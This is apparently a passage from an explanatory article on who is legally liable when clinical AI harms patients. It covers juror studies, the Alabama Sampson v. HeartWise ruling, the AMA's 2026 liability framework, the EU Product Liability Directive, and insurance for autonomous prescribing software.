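Among the US adults, following the AI's advice raised the doctor's rating by 0.42, whichever dose she gave, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. A doctor who gives standard care against the AI's advice is therefore judged about the same as one who follows the AI's advice to depart from standard care. A doctor who departs from standard care against the AI's advice is judged worst.

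Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not stop doctors from using AI, and that it gives them a strong incentive to follow AI advice that matches standard care. This incentive has a drawback, because some of the errors that most need catching are in advice that looks ordinary but is wrong for a particular patient.

The ratings were above the midpoint of the scale in every version, whereas most of Bernstein's jurors sided against a radiologist who had overruled the AI. Participants answered different questions about different cases. Choosing a dose is a matter of judgment, but a missed bleed looks like a plain failure in hindsight. The German physicians worked at academic hospitals and may not judge colleagues as experienced court experts would. Participants in all these experiments read a short account, whereas real jurors hear days of testimony and deliberate together.

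Jurors may also blame the person closest to the patient first. According to Bettelheim, Johns Hopkins researchers noted in *JAMA Health Forum* that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Elish called this pattern a moral crumple zone. Bernstein fears that it will lead to defensive medicine, in which doctors order scans they think are unnecessary because disagreeing with the software is too risky.

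### The heart-screening case in Alabama

Few courts have ruled on liability for clinical AI errors. The ruling commentators cite concerns Joshua Sampson, who visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015, at age 29. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and Sampson wanted to know whether he had inherited it. The clinic used a screening program licensed from a company called HeartWise. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas, where employees entered them into software that marked each result as normal or abnormal.

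The software marked Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the images themselves before Sampson died. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner gave him a clean bill of health. Less than three weeks later, he collapsed and died of an inherited heart condition that the screening had not revealed.

His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and the two doctors who owned it. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial. In May 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court reversed part of that decision, in the opinion reproduced in Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*:

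| Defendant | Negligence claim | Fraud claim |
|---|---|---|
| HeartWise | Dismissed | Revived |
| The clinic | Revived | Dismissed |
| The two doctors | Revived | None made |

The developer HeartWise escaped liability partly because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, which is the reason given in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). According to FindLaw's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, HeartWise argued that the duty belonged solely to the clinic and its doctors, and the court agreed that interpreting the results was not the company's job. But the widow who sued had never alleged in her complaint that HeartWise designed the program negligently. Her own cardiologist also declined to criticize the company, saying that the program suited people in their 50s and blaming the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through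 it. A patient who alleged bad design and brought an expert to support the claim might do better.

The fraud claim shows the legal risk to companies whose advertising promises more than their contracts do. In court, HeartWise called its product a screening program, not a diagnostic one, but its brochure said that the assessment "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for conditions including heart disease. The court found enough evidence that Sampson had relied on the company's claims for a jury to consider the fraud claim, but it did not find that HeartWise had committed fraud. One justice dissented on this point, noting that Sampson had written on a clinic form that he heard about the program from his sister.

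The case is a weak precedent for clinical AI. The software applied protocols that a doctor had developed, so it doesn't seem to have involved machine learning. The court revived the claims against the doctors on procedural grounds, because the doctors had never asked the trial court to dismiss them. It did not decide how carefully a doctor must check a "normal" report.

More rulings may come soon. Berlin found that lawsuits in Cook County, Illinois, followed each new imaging technology sooner than the last. The first suit came more than ten years after ultrasound was introduced, eight years after CT and four years after MRI. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are already holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. He was talking about AI in general, and experts say fields such as radiology still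 have few precedents.

### What the AMA wants

On October 29, 2026, the AMA published a framework on who should answer for failures of clinical AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). It gives physicians, developers and health care organizations distinct responsibilities. Its premise is that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much of the technology is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Tanner says accountability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm.

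Bruce (2026) notes in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract agrees to cover the other's losses. If a hospital has indemnified a vendor and a patient wins a case against that vendor, the hospital pays. A large vendor may be able to insist on such a clause even for harm caused by faults in its own product.

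In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limits and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organization to be responsible for harmful errors. This last demand fits the version of the thyroid case in which hospital policy forces a biopsy after every flag.

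The shield is harder to assess because much depends on the words "as intended." If a product's instructions tell the doctor to verify every output, then a doctor who misses an error arguably hasn't used it as intended, and the law would protect hardly anyone. If approving an output in good faith is enough, the law could protect a doctor who never reads what she signs. The AMA gives the sympathetic example of a doctor who receives a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results that she couldn't check. A law limited to errors that a reasonable doctor couldn't have found would cover her, but she should already have a good defense to a negligence claim, so she would mainly gain protection from being sued at all.

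Shielding doctors from liability could also hurt patients. If the law barred claims against doctors and left claims against developers as hard to prove as they are now, some injured patients would get no compensation. Moving liability to developers protects patients only if patients can also get the evidence they need to prove their claims.

Hospitals generally agree with the AMA about developers' responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups have asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. They have a point, since a hospital can't easily find flaws in a model it can't inspect. But a rule aimed only at developers would ignore the hospital's own choices about tools and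 workload.

AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach and opposes post-release monitoring requirements that burden products regardless of their actual risk. That position is reasonable for a low-risk scheduling tool, but the company's own monitoring may be the only way to learn that a diagnostic tool flags too many cysts. The FDA regulates only software that counts as a medical device, so even a strict rule would not cover many AI products in hospitals.

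### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has done more than the US to make claims against developers easier. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, treats software, including AI, as a product, whether a company sells it on a device or supplies it online. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

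Under the directive, a patient must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not fault. Several provisions deal with the problem of proof:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once she has shown that it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.
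- The company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to her, and a doctor's failure to catch the error doesn't reduce what the company owes her.

A clause like the one in HeartWise's license would therefore be much less useful to a developer in Europe, at least after the patient had shown that the software was defective.

A patient may still find it difficult to prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The tool in Geneva and the trainees both missed some brain bleeds, so one missed bleed doesn't make a tool defective. A patient would probably have to show that the tool missed more bleeds than it should have, or missed a kind that any competent tool would find. The thyroid patient would need similar evidence about cysts. A company can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific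 knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict that defense.

The directive does not cover the doctor's own negligence, which remains a matter for national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### Insurance for software that acts alone

If software treats patients without a doctor's approval, there may be no doctor to sue. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that hospitals and the leading AI companies are in a "standoff" over who will control AI agents and take responsibility for them. In most US states, he said, the health care provider is liable when an AI tool harms a patient. Doctronic, the company renewing prescriptions in Utah, has malpractice insurance, which he sees as a sign that technology companies may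 accept a share of liability. Utah is considering shared liability of this kind.

Insurance makes it more likely that an injured patient will be paid, but it doesn't determine who is liable. An insurer pays only when the company it covers would have to. It can also reward safer products with lower premiums, but it needs a record of claims to do so. Doctronic's pilot, in which doctors approve the renewals, provides little of that data.

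Software also makes losses harder to predict. A doctor who overlooks a stomach ulcer endangers one patient. If a faulty update stopped a chatbot from asking about ulcers, hundreds of people taking blood thinners could get dangerous renewals before anybody noticed, and all their claims would fall on one policy. To be "adequate", as the AMA demands, the insurance would have to cover many such claims at once.

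Some lawmakers have considered making an AI company itself a health care provider. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model state law from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Under this law, a licensed company could diagnose and prescribe through AI without a human reviewing each case, and it would have a provider–patient relationship with anyone who relied on the service. Such a company would find it much harder than HeartWise did to argue that only doctors owed the patient a duty.

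The same bill makes the license easy to get, because a company automatically receives a provisional one on its own sworn statement if the state doesn't decide within 90 days. Idaho and Iowa legislators introduced earlier versions this year, but neither passed. The AMA opposes licensing AI as a physician, but it also wants companies to bear liability, and a license that came with a clear duty to patients would partly achieve that.

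### When liability and blame differ

A court can reasonably make someone pay for harm even if they did nothing wrong. A developer that tested its tool well and published the risks may deserve no blame for a rare error, but it can spread the cost over all its sales, while an injured patient would have to bear it alone. Strict product liability can therefore fill the financial part of a responsibility gap without a finding of fault.

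A doctor can also be to blame without being liable. If she signs AI-drafted notes without reading them, no patient can sue her for it until one of the notes does harm. Courts could hardly investigate every careless signature, and her employer is better placed to stop her.

The treatment of doctors who overrule AI is harder to defend. In the first version of the thyroid case, the endocrinologist was mainly to blame because she ordered the biopsy to protect herself, without checking how often such flags were wrong (49 times in 50). Yet Bernstein's results suggest that ordering it was legally safer. Suppose she had instead explained the odds, the patient had declined the biopsy, and the nodule had turned out to be the one in 50 that was cancerous. She would have done nothing wrong, but jurors who heard only that the AI had found the cancer might well have ruled against her.

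This isn't necessary to compensate patients, and it gives doctors a reason to accept flags they believe are false, which defeats the purpose of having them check. Jurors can judge such a doctor fairly only if they hear the figure of 49 in 50, so someone must measure and publish it. The AMA's demand that companies disclose how their products perform could therefore do more good than the liability shield it wants for doctors.
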